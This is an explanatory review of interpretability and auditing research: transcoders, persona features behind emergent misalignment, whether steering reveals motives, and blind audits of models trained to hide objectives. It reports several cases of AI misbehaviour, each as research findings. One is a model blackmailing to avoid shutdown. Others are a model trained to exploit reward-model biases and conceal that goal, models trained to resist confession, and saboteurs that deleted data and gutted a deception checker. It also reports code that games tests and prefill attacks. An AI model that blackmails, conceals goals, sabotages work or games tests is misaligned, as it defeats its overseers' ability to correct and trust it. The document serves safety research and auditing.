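The third method doesn't depend on a particular prompt. Each feature adds a direction to the residual stream, and each later feature has an encoder row that determines what activates it. The dot product of the direction and the encoder row is the weight between the two features, which shows how strongly the earlier one excites or suppresses the later one. But two features can have a large weight between them and never be active on the same text. Researchers at Anthropic therefore use a measure, TWERA, that adjusts each weight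 for how much the two features are active together. It gives a ranked list of later features for each feature. The ranking describes typical text, so a highly ranked connection may play no part in a given answer.

*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, a short note from May 2026, tested the method on features from a type of transcoder. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass in one word, two very similar features were active on "green". Both were most active on passages about green, and both promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing. The weights helped to explain the difference. The effective feature connected to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green", while the ineffective one connected to features for hex codes, the numerical codes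 for colours on web pages. When the researchers then asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the previously ineffective feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

For a broader test, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature could change the answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be that one. In the table, a score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

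| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Top activating passages | 0.457 |
| Passages and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Passages and later features | 0.381 |
| All of these | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. The later features helped only modestly. In a group of five, the improvement from 0.457 to 0.355 would move the right feature from an average rank of 2.8 to 2.4. The sample of ten groups is also small, and the researchers ask readers to treat the note like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

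Their last example is closer to a motive. In a test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. The researchers tried several features related to desperation, and only one made the model resort to blackmail. That feature was also the only one that led to later features about acting on desperation, while the others led to features about discussing it.

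### Features behind emergent misalignment

OpenAI has used these methods to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. For example, after training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 44 prompts and kept the 1,000 features (out of 2.1 million) whose average activation had risen most. They then steered with each one, graded the answers, and narrowed the list to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment while leaving at most 10 per cent of answers incoherent.

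The strongest of the ten features, called the toxic persona feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It is also active on prompts that try to get round a model's rules by having it play a transgressive character. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature produced answers in the style of a comic villain, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. Several of the other features concern sarcasm, and one of these did cause factual errors.

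Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model learned many characters from its training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with the rest of their behaviour. In support, they found that steering the original model towards the toxic persona, without any fine-tuning, made the incorrect advice easier to predict. The model's loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice.

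A large rise in activation does not guarantee a large effect. The toxic persona feature ranked tenth by increase, and another of the final ten ranked 573rd. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore selected features by attribution, which also removes the need for a comparison model. They sampled 35 pairs of answers from a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. Each pair contained one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt. The 100 features with the largest differences in attribution included more that could steer models towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by activation difference, and their average effect was larger. The words closest to the directions of these features included "outrage", "fraudulent" and "hacker".

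They repeated the procedure with a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. The same feature, which they call "provocative", ranked first in both studies. It is most active on heated political argument, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent, more than any other feature they tested. Flattering a user and recommending crimes don't obviously serve a common aim, but both could come from an extravagant manner, so the feature looks more like a style than a goal.

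Fine-tuning on bad advice also makes some features less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, also from December 2025, found that restoring one of them, associated with clear practical explanation, brought misalignment below 1 per cent in every misaligned model. Many of the features that could restore good behaviour caused little misalignment when pushed the other way. One of the best at restoring it is most active on grief-filled notices and expressions of deep remorse. A lack of such text presumably did not make the models misaligned, so a feature that stops a behaviour may have little to do with what caused it.

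### From steering to motive

If turning up a feature makes a model misbehave, this may show only that steering can push the model that way, not that the feature is its motive for misbehaving. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) says that steering finds a "control handle" and that further evidence is needed to show that the model uses it.

In an example adapted from *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a feature tracks a concept and can steer the output, but the model doesn't use the feature to compute that output. Suppose an activation has three numbers and the output is the sum of the last two. The activation is (1, 0, 1) when the concept is present and (0, 0, 0) when it is absent. The first number tracks the concept but doesn't affect the output, the second could affect the output but is always zero, and the third tracks the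 concept and determines the output. A feature with direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has a dot product with the activation of 0.71 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Adding the direction when the concept is absent raises the output from 0 to 0.71, and subtracting it when the concept is present lowers the output from 1 to 0.29. Steering changes the output through the second number, but without steering the output depends only on the third, which the feature's direction doesn't include.

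*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) reports a case where steering misleads. A feature in a small Gemma model is active on names that the model doesn't recognise. When the researchers steered with this feature at the strength used in earlier work, the model declined to answer 79 per cent of questions about such names, up from 33 per cent. But that strength was far outside the feature's natural range. When they set the feature to a value near the top of that range, at the name's last token, the refusal rate rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also copied the feature's value from questions about unknown names into matched questions about known ones. This transferred 12 per cent of the normal difference in the model's behaviour, also indistinguishable from zero.

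Their method can detect when a model uses a concept it represents. In another small model, a set of 147 features for grammatical number accounted for about 95 per cent of the difference between preferring "is" and preferring "are". One result for Llama 3.1 8B is harder to interpret. Copying in the natural value of a direction for unfamiliar names reproduced 89 per cent of the difference in declining to answer, but removing the direction reduced that difference by only 7 per cent. The direction was therefore nearly enough to produce the behaviour, though the model hardly depended on it at that point. Later layers may have compensated for the loss, in which case the 7 per cent figure understates the direction's role.

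OpenAI steered GPT-4o at a strength of at most 0.75 times the typical size of an activation, compared with about twice in the Gemma work. Even that may have been unnaturally strong. Each token has 64 active features, and if they were perpendicular and contributed equally, each would have an eighth of the activation's length, so the steering would be up to six times the size of a single feature's usual contribution.

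Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, raise a different problem: many directions can have the same effect. If later layers ignore some direction v₀, then steering with d + v₀ gives the same output as steering with d, so we can't tell from the output which of them the model uses. Their experiments are less convincing than this argument. In one, two sentiment vectors pointing in largely opposite directions had similar effects, but this could also happen if neither did much. The objection applies somewhat less to SAE features, because training selects them for how well they reconstruct activations, not for their effect on behaviour.

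The best reply is that the evidence for persona features goes beyond steering. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active in every misaligned model they examined, and that this increase perfectly separated those models from the aligned ones. The feature's activity rose when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, before their evaluation detected any misalignment. Steering worked in both directions, and the feature's effect on the training loss explains why fine-tuning would strengthen it. A feature that affected the model only when researchers steered it would be unlikely to pass all these tests.

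An intervention during training strengthens the reply. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical answers after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf used the differences in the model's activations to find a small set of directions. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. However, removing the persona directions also eliminated the narrow bad behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The model may not have learned that behaviour at all, in which case the result would not explain why learning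 it normally leads to broader misalignment.

Together, these findings make it likely that persona representations help cause emergent misalignment. But a cause of behaviour need not be a motive. Alcohol can make someone more likely to start a fight without being what they are fighting for. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a similar case in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, using directions computed from stories about emotions. In a blackmail scenario like the one above, the direction for desperation became more active as the model weighed its options and decided to blackmail. Steering towards desperation raised the blackmail rate from its usual 22 per cent and made the model cheat more on impossible coding tasks. Steering away from nervousness also raised the blackmail rate. These directions seem to work like moods, which affect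 how readily the model does something drastic, whatever its goal.

To show that an edit has changed a goal, researchers would need to see the model work out new ways to reach the new goal. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran a similar test on something simpler than a goal. They trained models to track a position through a series of moves, then changed the internal record of the current position. In 80 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the version of the task, the main model applied the next move to the altered position. When they changed the move, the answer changed to match. A successful edit to a goal should likewise combine with the model's other information about its situation. Strong steering towards anger in Anthropic's blackmail scenario did not have this effect. The model revealed the affair to the whole company,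 and so gave up the leverage it could have used to avoid being replaced.

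## Which tools uncovered hidden objectives in models trained to have them

Steering experiments usually begin with a behaviour that researchers have already noticed, but an auditor who receives a new model doesn't know what to look for, or whether there is anything to find. To learn which tools help such an auditor, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and ask people who don't know the objective to investigate it.

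The best-documented case is the sycophantic model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built at Anthropic and had four teams audit (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Sheshadri and colleagues later reproduced the model on Llama.

### Building the model

The researchers started with Claude 3.5 Haiku and had another model write 522,670 documents about an invented Oxford study, which had supposedly found 52 biases in reward models. The documents stress that users don't share these biases, so a model that caters to the reward models scores higher with them but serves users worse. After training on the documents, the model assigned an average probability of 90 per cent to the right answers on multiple-choice questions about this fictional world, compared with 42 per cent for ordinary Haiku.

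The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of the biases. The researchers told it to maximise its reward-model score and let it plan each answer in a hidden scratchpad. They then deleted the instruction and the plans, and fine-tuned the model on the roughly 74,000 question-and-answer pairs that remained. Next, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for each of the 47 biases an answer exploited and heavily penalised it for mentioning reward-model biases. In a quarter of the prompts used for reinforcement learning, another model tried to extract the secret. The model discussed the biases in 39 per cent of its replies to such attempts before reinforcement learning and in 3 per cent afterwards.

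A model that pursued high scores would have its own reason to hide that objective, because one of the 47 biases is that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit to flaws in training.

### Whether the objective generalised

A model could exploit 47 biases by learning a separate habit for each, so Marks and colleagues tested the five biases they had held out of the second stage, such as ending a poem with a verse about the poem itself. The table gives the share of answers that exploited a bias, out of those where it could have applied.

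| Stage of training | Trained biases | Held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

Ordinary Haiku's figures are above zero because it sometimes does what a bias calls for anyway, such as including chocolate in a recipe. Use of the held-out biases rose more than use of the trained ones. The fine-tuning data had accidentally included a few examples of the held-out biases, so the researchers trained another version without fine-tuning, and its use of those biases rose too. When they skipped the documents instead, the held-out rate rose only from 17 to 20 per cent. The model apparently had to read about a bias before the rest of the training could lead it to exploit that bias.

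In a second test, the prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported a new bias, such as a fondness for blocks of computer code. The model then had to answer a question about a different article. It applied the new bias more often when the first article attributed it to reward models rather than to mathematicians or academic reviewers. Before the second stage of training, the attribution had made almost no difference. This result comes close to the test of recombination, in which a goal combines with a new fact to produce behaviour that nobody trained. However, a version of the model that had never been trained on the documents also showed some increase, and the researchers aren't sure why.

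Even the finished model exploited the held-out biases in fewer than half of the cases where it could have, so reward-model approval is only one of the things that shape its answers.

Marks and colleagues say that a model has an objective if its behavior is consistent with pursuing that objective across a wide variety of settings, including new ones. The model doesn't have to represent the objective internally. By this definition, the auditors in their study had to identify a disposition, though they could look for it in the model's representations.

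### The blind game

Three of the four teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, including 4.5 million text sequences, about 450 of which contained the invented documents. The fourth team could only send the model text and read its replies. To win, a team had to explain why the model ended its poems with a verse about the poem, and to identify more than 90 per cent of the biases. A team that knew about the Oxford study could easily get the list, because the model would describe all 52 biases when asked about the study directly. The researchers therefore measured how long each team took to discover that the model had this fictional knowledge.

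| Team | Access | Route | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | A feature for reward-model biases | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | Features and prefill attacks, then a feature for reward-model biases | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, data, no SAEs | Prefill attacks, then a keyword search of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Text only | Did not find the objective | 14+ | 70+ |

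One researcher was responsible for Team 1's success. The instructions mentioned "potentially concerning" behaviours, so the researcher ran the model on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and went through the features active at the full stop, strongest first. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one about biases in reward models. The invented documents activated it most.

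Team 2 first chatted with the model and listed its odd behaviours. It then found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed course, for example to recommend a film, and examined features with similar directions. One of these led to 44 training examples in which the developers had forgotten to delete the scratchpad markers. The team used the markers in a prefill attack, which means writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting the model continue. This brought out more strange behaviours. Finally, the team put the behaviours it had found into a single prompt, and the eighth most active feature on that prompt was about reward-model biases.

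Team 3 also used prefill attacks. It started the model's answer with a supposedly hidden note about what not to mention and sampled hundreds of continuations. Some referred to reward models and the Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for these terms when it found the documents by searching instead for the name of an invented person, which appeared both in a training example and in the documents.

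Team 4 came close to uncovering the hidden objective. It noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. But it could not rule out that the developers had trained each quirk directly, and it identified fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours.

The times are a poor measure of the tools. Anthropic had planned only one team with SAEs, and split it in two after one member found the documents before most of the others had woken up. So the 1.5 hours is the time of the fastest person in a larger group. That person had also trained the feature dictionaries that Team 1 mainly used. Another researcher, who tried a prototype of the game beforehand with the same access as Teams 1 and 2, failed after nine hours. Team 3 had no SAEs but was still faster than Team 2, which had them.

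The training data probably mattered more. Team 3 had the weights but, like Team 4, worked with the model only through text. The main difference in what they used was the data, though Team 4, unlike Team 3, came from outside Anthropic.

### What the features added

At first, Marks and colleagues took Team 1's result as a case of SAEs revealing knowledge that the model was hiding. They then tried semantic search, which uses a small separate model to turn the query and every document into vectors, then finds the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. One of the invented documents ranked 20th in the whole corpus when the query was Team 1's sentence, and one ranked first when the query was the prompt on which Team 2 found its feature.

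Semantic search does not use the audited model, so it cannot reveal what is hidden in it. Team 1's feature may have been active simply because the sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving oddly. Semantic search also takes much less compute than training an SAE.

Similar wording does not explain two other findings, which come from a million-feature SAE that the researchers trained after the game. The first concerns demonstrations of the biases, such as an exchange in which the user asks what wedding rings are made of and the model includes the atomic number of gold in its answer. Searches with such demonstrations usually failed because the exchanges had nothing to do with AI. But a feature for reward-model biases ranked 18th in total activation on both the exchange about rings and an omelette recipe with chocolate.

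Second, the researchers ran the model on 100 ordinary one-question chats and found 83 features that were active more than 90 per cent of the time on the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. Two of these were features for reward-model biases. If goals are represented concepts, we would expect roughly this of the sycophantic model, since the concept of these biases is active whatever the user asks about.

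The second finding calls for some caution because Marks and colleagues looked at this token only after noticing a reward-model feature there. It would also help to know whether the same features are active as often in the informed model, which was trained on the documents but has not yet learned to act on them. If so, the features may reflect what the model learned from text about AI assistants rather than its goals.

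The researchers also searched for features that cause the biased answers. They measured a feature's steering effect as

SE = log p(C | (1 + α)f) − log p(C | (1 − α)f)

where C is the text that shows the bias, f is the feature's normal activation and α is the strength of the intervention. A feature that promotes the behaviour should have a positive effect. The table gives the best rank that any feature for reward-model biases achieved on six biased answers, with α set to 4. A dash means that none was in the top 100.

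| Behaviour | By total activation | By steering effect | By size of effect, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic numbers after elements | 18 | – | 63 |
| Chocolate in a recipe | 18 | 3 | 5 |
| Exclamation marks in Portuguese | 40 | – | 16 |
| Closing verse about the poem | 51 | 7 | 8 |
| Colour words in Spanish | 62 | 17 | 30 |
| Compliments in Chinese | 27 | – | 3 |

For compliments in Chinese, a feature ranks third by the size of its effect but is missing from the signed ranking, so its effect must be strongly negative, meaning that raising the feature made the compliment less likely. The same reasoning applies to atomic numbers and exclamation marks. Marks and colleagues did not understand why these effects were negative. The strength of the intervention may be partly responsible, because with α at 4 the lower setting multiplies the feature's activation by −3, which never happens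 naturally. But the compliment shows the same pattern with α at 1, which compares twice the normal activation with none.

The features evidently influence these answers, but in some cases in the opposite direction from what their labels suggest. Ignoring the sign of that influence surfaces these features, though the researchers chose this method after seeing the results and are unsure whether it would work elsewhere.

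### Automated auditors and a replication

People can play such a game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic had AI agents play it instead. A single agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools won 13 per cent of the time. The agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. In one run, an agent used interpretability tools to hypothesise that the model recommends bottled water too often, and then confirmed that it had this bias, one of the 47. The researchers found that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. But they had developed the agents on the same game, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

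The replication on Llama tests how much the original results depended on the details of Anthropic's model. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the second training stage with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. When they instead fine-tuned only on high-scoring answers, the model generalised less well to the held-out biases.

Some methods that revealed the original model's biases did not work on the Llama copy. When Marks and colleagues had their model write the user's side of the conversation, 1.2 per cent of the resulting texts revealed information about the biases. When the model continued a passage that described the assistant in the third person, 11.4 per cent did. Both rates were close to zero for the Llama model after it was trained in concealment.

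Sheshadri and colleagues then used an SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on the ordinary Llama model, without the invented documents. They added up each feature's activation at the start of the assistant's turn over many prompts and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these, feature 30277, is active when the model exploits a bias, for example by citing a country's population, recommending a film or encouraging the user to vote. It is also active on the invented documents when they describe the biases or mention the Oxford study. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a common mechanism behind these behaviours.

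In the ordinary Llama model, though, the same feature activates mainly on technical and scientific content, including chemistry and machine learning. An auditor who relied on a label from the ordinary model might overlook it. Its activity doesn't show that it causes the biased answers. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a blind game, and they say they don't know whether finding the feature would have led anyone to the objective.

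### AuditBench

Results from one model and its copy may depend on how the researchers trained them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The stricter method also penalised confessions directly and reduced the confession rate to 2 per cent or less.

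Claude Haiku 4.5 was the investigator. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each run. With ordinary chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues reported about 37 per cent when they released the benchmark in March. The best tools were scaffolded, meaning a helper model wrote varied prompts for the investigator and collected the answers.

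| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. Without the helper model, the same techniques did no better than chat. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped little on any type of model.

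Tools that read or change activations helped most on models trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stricter secrecy training, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. No tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and then gone through the stricter training. These models may be the more relevant cases if a real hidden goal would arise from a model's experience in training and not from documents describing the goal.

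SAEs did help in some cases. One model is sceptical of AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs. When it could also see which SAE features were active, including some for AI governance and criticism of government, it asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 runs. Three other tools helped more, raising the number to 14 or 15.

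The AuditBench experiments also show that an investigator can miss the answer even when a tool provides the right evidence. Another model writes code that passes the given tests without solving the problem. The SAE tool listed a relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Steering models towards honesty also distracted the investigator, because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have and it followed these false leads. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better investigators may narrow the gap between what tools reveal and what investigators find.

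The SAE test was also quite narrow. The tool showed features from 50 generic prompts, so it may miss a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. Some of the models may also not reliably show the behaviour planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked whether 13 smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B, showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen. Only 7 did. The main AuditBench results come from the Llama versions, which may be more reliable.

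Many of the 14 behaviours are also not obviously goals. Becoming more cheerful over a conversation looks like a habit, while favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached seems closer to a goal. A tool's average success rate includes both kinds, so it only roughly measures how well the tool finds goals.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

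An auditor with access to the model before its final training can look for what changed. This is called model diffing. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use only the scores that each version assigns to possible next tokens. For a token v in a context x, they compute

Δ = score of v in the fine-tuned model − score of v in the base model

They do this at many positions in ordinary web text and count how often each token is among those whose scores increase most. A model that has learned false facts about baking cakes may give "cake" a higher score even in text unrelated to baking, although the score is still too low for the word to appear in its answers. In models with implanted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

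The method finds traces of training, which may be unrelated to any goal. When Kocher and colleagues grouped the tokens for a model trained on cakes and computer code, one group was almost entirely words in capitals, because the training documents had headings in capitals.

Other researchers have compared the weights. Each weight matrix in the fine-tuned model differs from the original by some matrix ΔW, which one can write as a sum of simple pieces:

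ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each piece, u and v are directions and σ is a size, and the pieces are ordered from largest σ to smallest. The post *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* proposes keeping only the first piece. On AuditBench models, this can preserve the implanted behaviour while removing the effects of training against confession. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) found large improvements over earlier methods on models trained on documents, but almost none on models trained on demonstrations. The same paper also amplified the differences between two models' token scores, which worked about as well without examining the weights.

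Researchers can also use SAEs to compare models by finding which features differ between them. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a language model that doesn't use features does about as well as an SAE-based method, and usually describes the differences more abstractly.

### Catching open saboteurs

If a model acts openly on a bad goal, an audit may not need interpretability. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to resist an audit. Samuel Bowman, who audits Anthropic's models before release, then had two hours to tell the three saboteurs from two harmless models, using about 2,100 test conversations that Petri had produced with each model.

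Bowman identified all five correctly. In one conversation, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that checks for deception by AI models. It stopped the crashes by deleting everything the program was supposed to check for. In another, a saboteur's private reasoning mentioned a hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic.

Petri's overall reports and average scores flagged only one of the three. Its summaries of individual conversations nearly always noted the sabotage, but these notes were easy to miss among thousands of others, partly because even the harmless models behaved erratically. Bowman caught the other two by reading the conversations with the highest scores. A sabotaging model would be much harder to catch if it made only plausible mistakes or behaved well whenever it suspected a test.

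### Concepts found, computations untraced

SAEs give auditors an account of what a model represents, as do the activation oracles in AuditBench, which are language models trained to describe activations in words. Steering shows whether a representation affects the output, but not through which steps. Chat and prefill attacks draw out a model's behavior and responses, and model diffing shows what training changed. Semantic search covers only the data. None of these methods traces how a concept leads to an answer.

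The teams solved the game before anyone had traced such steps in the sycophantic model. The member of Team 1 who had found the documents analysed the model's circuits only afterwards. The teams used features and training data to win, and their crucial discovery was which documents the model had been trained on. The informed model had been trained on the same documents, so a similar feature might have led an auditor to them just as quickly.

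## How a transcoder models what a layer computes

Researchers have to follow a concept through the MLP layers to see how it leads to an answer, and this is hard to do with SAE features. A feature that enters an MLP layer usually involves many neurons, and its effect on the layer's output depends on which of them the rest of the activation has made active. A researcher can change the feature on one prompt and measure the effect on a later feature, but the effect may be different on another prompt. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, imagine a test in which a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. The test would not show whether English surnames also activate it, or whether Polish surnames always do. To address this, they replace the layer with a transcoder, which imitates the layer using features.

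### The one change from a sparse autoencoder

An MLP layer takes in a vector x and produces a vector y, which the model adds to the residual stream. A transcoder takes in the same x and predicts y:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

ŷ = Df + c

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

These are the SAE's equations with one change: the target is the layer's output y, not the vector x that the transcoder receives.

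Each feature therefore has an input vector, its row of E, which determines what activates it, and an output vector, its column of D, which it adds to the layer's output. Dunefsky and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. In one late layer, the most important transcoder features were active on starting years in a certain range and promoted the years that follow. A handful of these features recovered most of the model's performance, which would have taken many more neurons. Even the full transcoder, however, did not quite match the original layer.

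Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, propose a variant called the skip transcoder:

ŷ = Df + Sx + c

The matrix S acts on the whole input without using features. An ordinary transcoder has only a few features active at once, so it can respond to changes in its input along only a few directions, while the real layer responds along many. S can model the part of the layer's computation that is the same linear transformation for every input. But the features don't show what S contributes, and Paulo and colleagues leave the analysis of S to future work.

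### Why influence splits into two factors

Suppose a later layer has its own transcoder. Its feature j has the encoder row eⱼ, and the vector entering that layer is x′. If the feature is active, its activation is

eⱼ · x′ + bⱼ

Leaving aside the rescaling step, x′ is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the earlier layers. One term in that sum is the output y of the earlier MLP layer, which contributes eⱼ · y. If the earlier transcoder is accurate, we can replace y with its prediction, where dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i:

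eⱼ · y ≈ eⱼ · (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c) = f₁(d₁ · eⱼ) + f₂(d₂ · eⱼ) + … + constant

The influence of feature i on feature j is therefore

fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The activation fᵢ depends on the prompt, but the dot product dᵢ · eⱼ depends only on the trained weights. If fᵢ is 3 and the dot product is 0.4, feature i adds 1.2 to feature j. When feature i is inactive, it adds nothing, but the dot product is still 0.4. With SAE features on either side of an MLP layer, fᵢ would instead be multiplied by a slope that changes with the prompt.

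Fixed connections let researchers learn about a feature without reading the text that activates it. Dunefsky and colleagues studied a feature in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small without looking at the words of any prompt. They traced its inputs back to features in the first layer, then used the weights to work out which tokens would activate those. They found semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket, so they guessed that the feature was active on semicolons in academic citations. The examples they had not looked at included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", which confirmed the guess.

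Shi and colleagues describe several limits of the formula. The fixed factor is a property of the transcoder, so it describes the model only as far as the transcoder is accurate. The derivation also assumes that feature j is active, so it can't show that feature i made it active. It covers only the direct path within one token position, and extending it through attention heads means treating the attention pattern as given. When feature directions overlap, as they do in superposition, the dot product between two features also includes contributions from others. For one feature in a one-layer language model, this interference was similar in size to the intended connections, so no cutoff could separate them.

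### Two models with the same concept

A small example shows what a transcoder could add to the search for a model's goal. Imagine two models, each with a residual stream of three numbers. The first number represents "raters like long answers". The second causes later layers to make the answer longer, and the third causes them to mention raters. On every text, the two models have identical activations up to the input of one MLP layer. On one prompt, that input is (3, 0, 0).

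In both models, the layer has a single neuron, n = ReLU(x₁ − 1), which equals 2 on this prompt. In the padding model, the layer outputs n × (0, 1, 0), so the stream becomes (3, 2, 0) and the answer gets longer. In the commenting model, the layer outputs n × (0, 0, 1), so the stream becomes (3, 0, 2) and the answer mentions what raters like but doesn't get longer.

An SAE on the layer's input has the same training data in both models, so if it starts from the same random weights, it learns the same feature, with direction (1, 0, 0) and an activation of 3. If the sparsity penalty is negligible and each transcoder finds the layer's own neuron, both transcoders have a feature with activation 2, but its decoder direction is (0, 1, 0) in the padding model and (0, 0, 1) in the commenting model. Suppose a later feature for continuing to write has the encoder row (0, 0.5, 0). The transcoder feature's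 influence on it is 2 × 0.5 = 1 in the padding model and 2 × 0 = 0 in the commenting model.

The two transcoder features activate on exactly the same texts and differ only in their outputs, so an auditor who used a transcoder just to get another list of labelled features would miss the difference between the models.

The example assumes that training changed only one layer and nothing before it. Real fine-tuning changes many layers and may also change when the concept is active, which an SAE could detect. An SAE placed after the layer could also distinguish the models by finding "keep writing" in the padding model and "mention raters" in the commenting model, though it wouldn't show that the concept of raters' preferences was the cause. Steering with that concept would distinguish them too. The example also assumes that the changed layer is an MLP layer, not an attention layer, and that the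 transcoder finds the mechanism the layer actually uses.

Even the padding model may not have a goal. It passes the test of use but might fail the test of recombination, because if it learned that raters now preferred short answers, nothing in this layer would make its answers shorter.

### How transcoders compare with SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoder features about as easy to understand as SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 features of each kind from Pythia-410M, a small open model, they found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. Across three models, replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder harmed predictions no more than using an SAE with similar sparsity, and sometimes less. However, they had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders. Shi and colleagues point to a conflicting result from Google's Gemma Scope project, where transcoders did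 worse than SAEs at all six layers tested.

In January 2025, Paulo and colleagues ran a broader comparison, training SAEs and skip transcoders on the MLP layers of four models, with 32 features active per token. They automatically labelled about 500 features of each kind. The table shows how accurately the labels predicted which passages activate a feature, and how much the model's prediction loss increased when they replaced the layer's output with that of the SAE or skip transcoder.

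| Model | Label accuracy, SAE | Label accuracy, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

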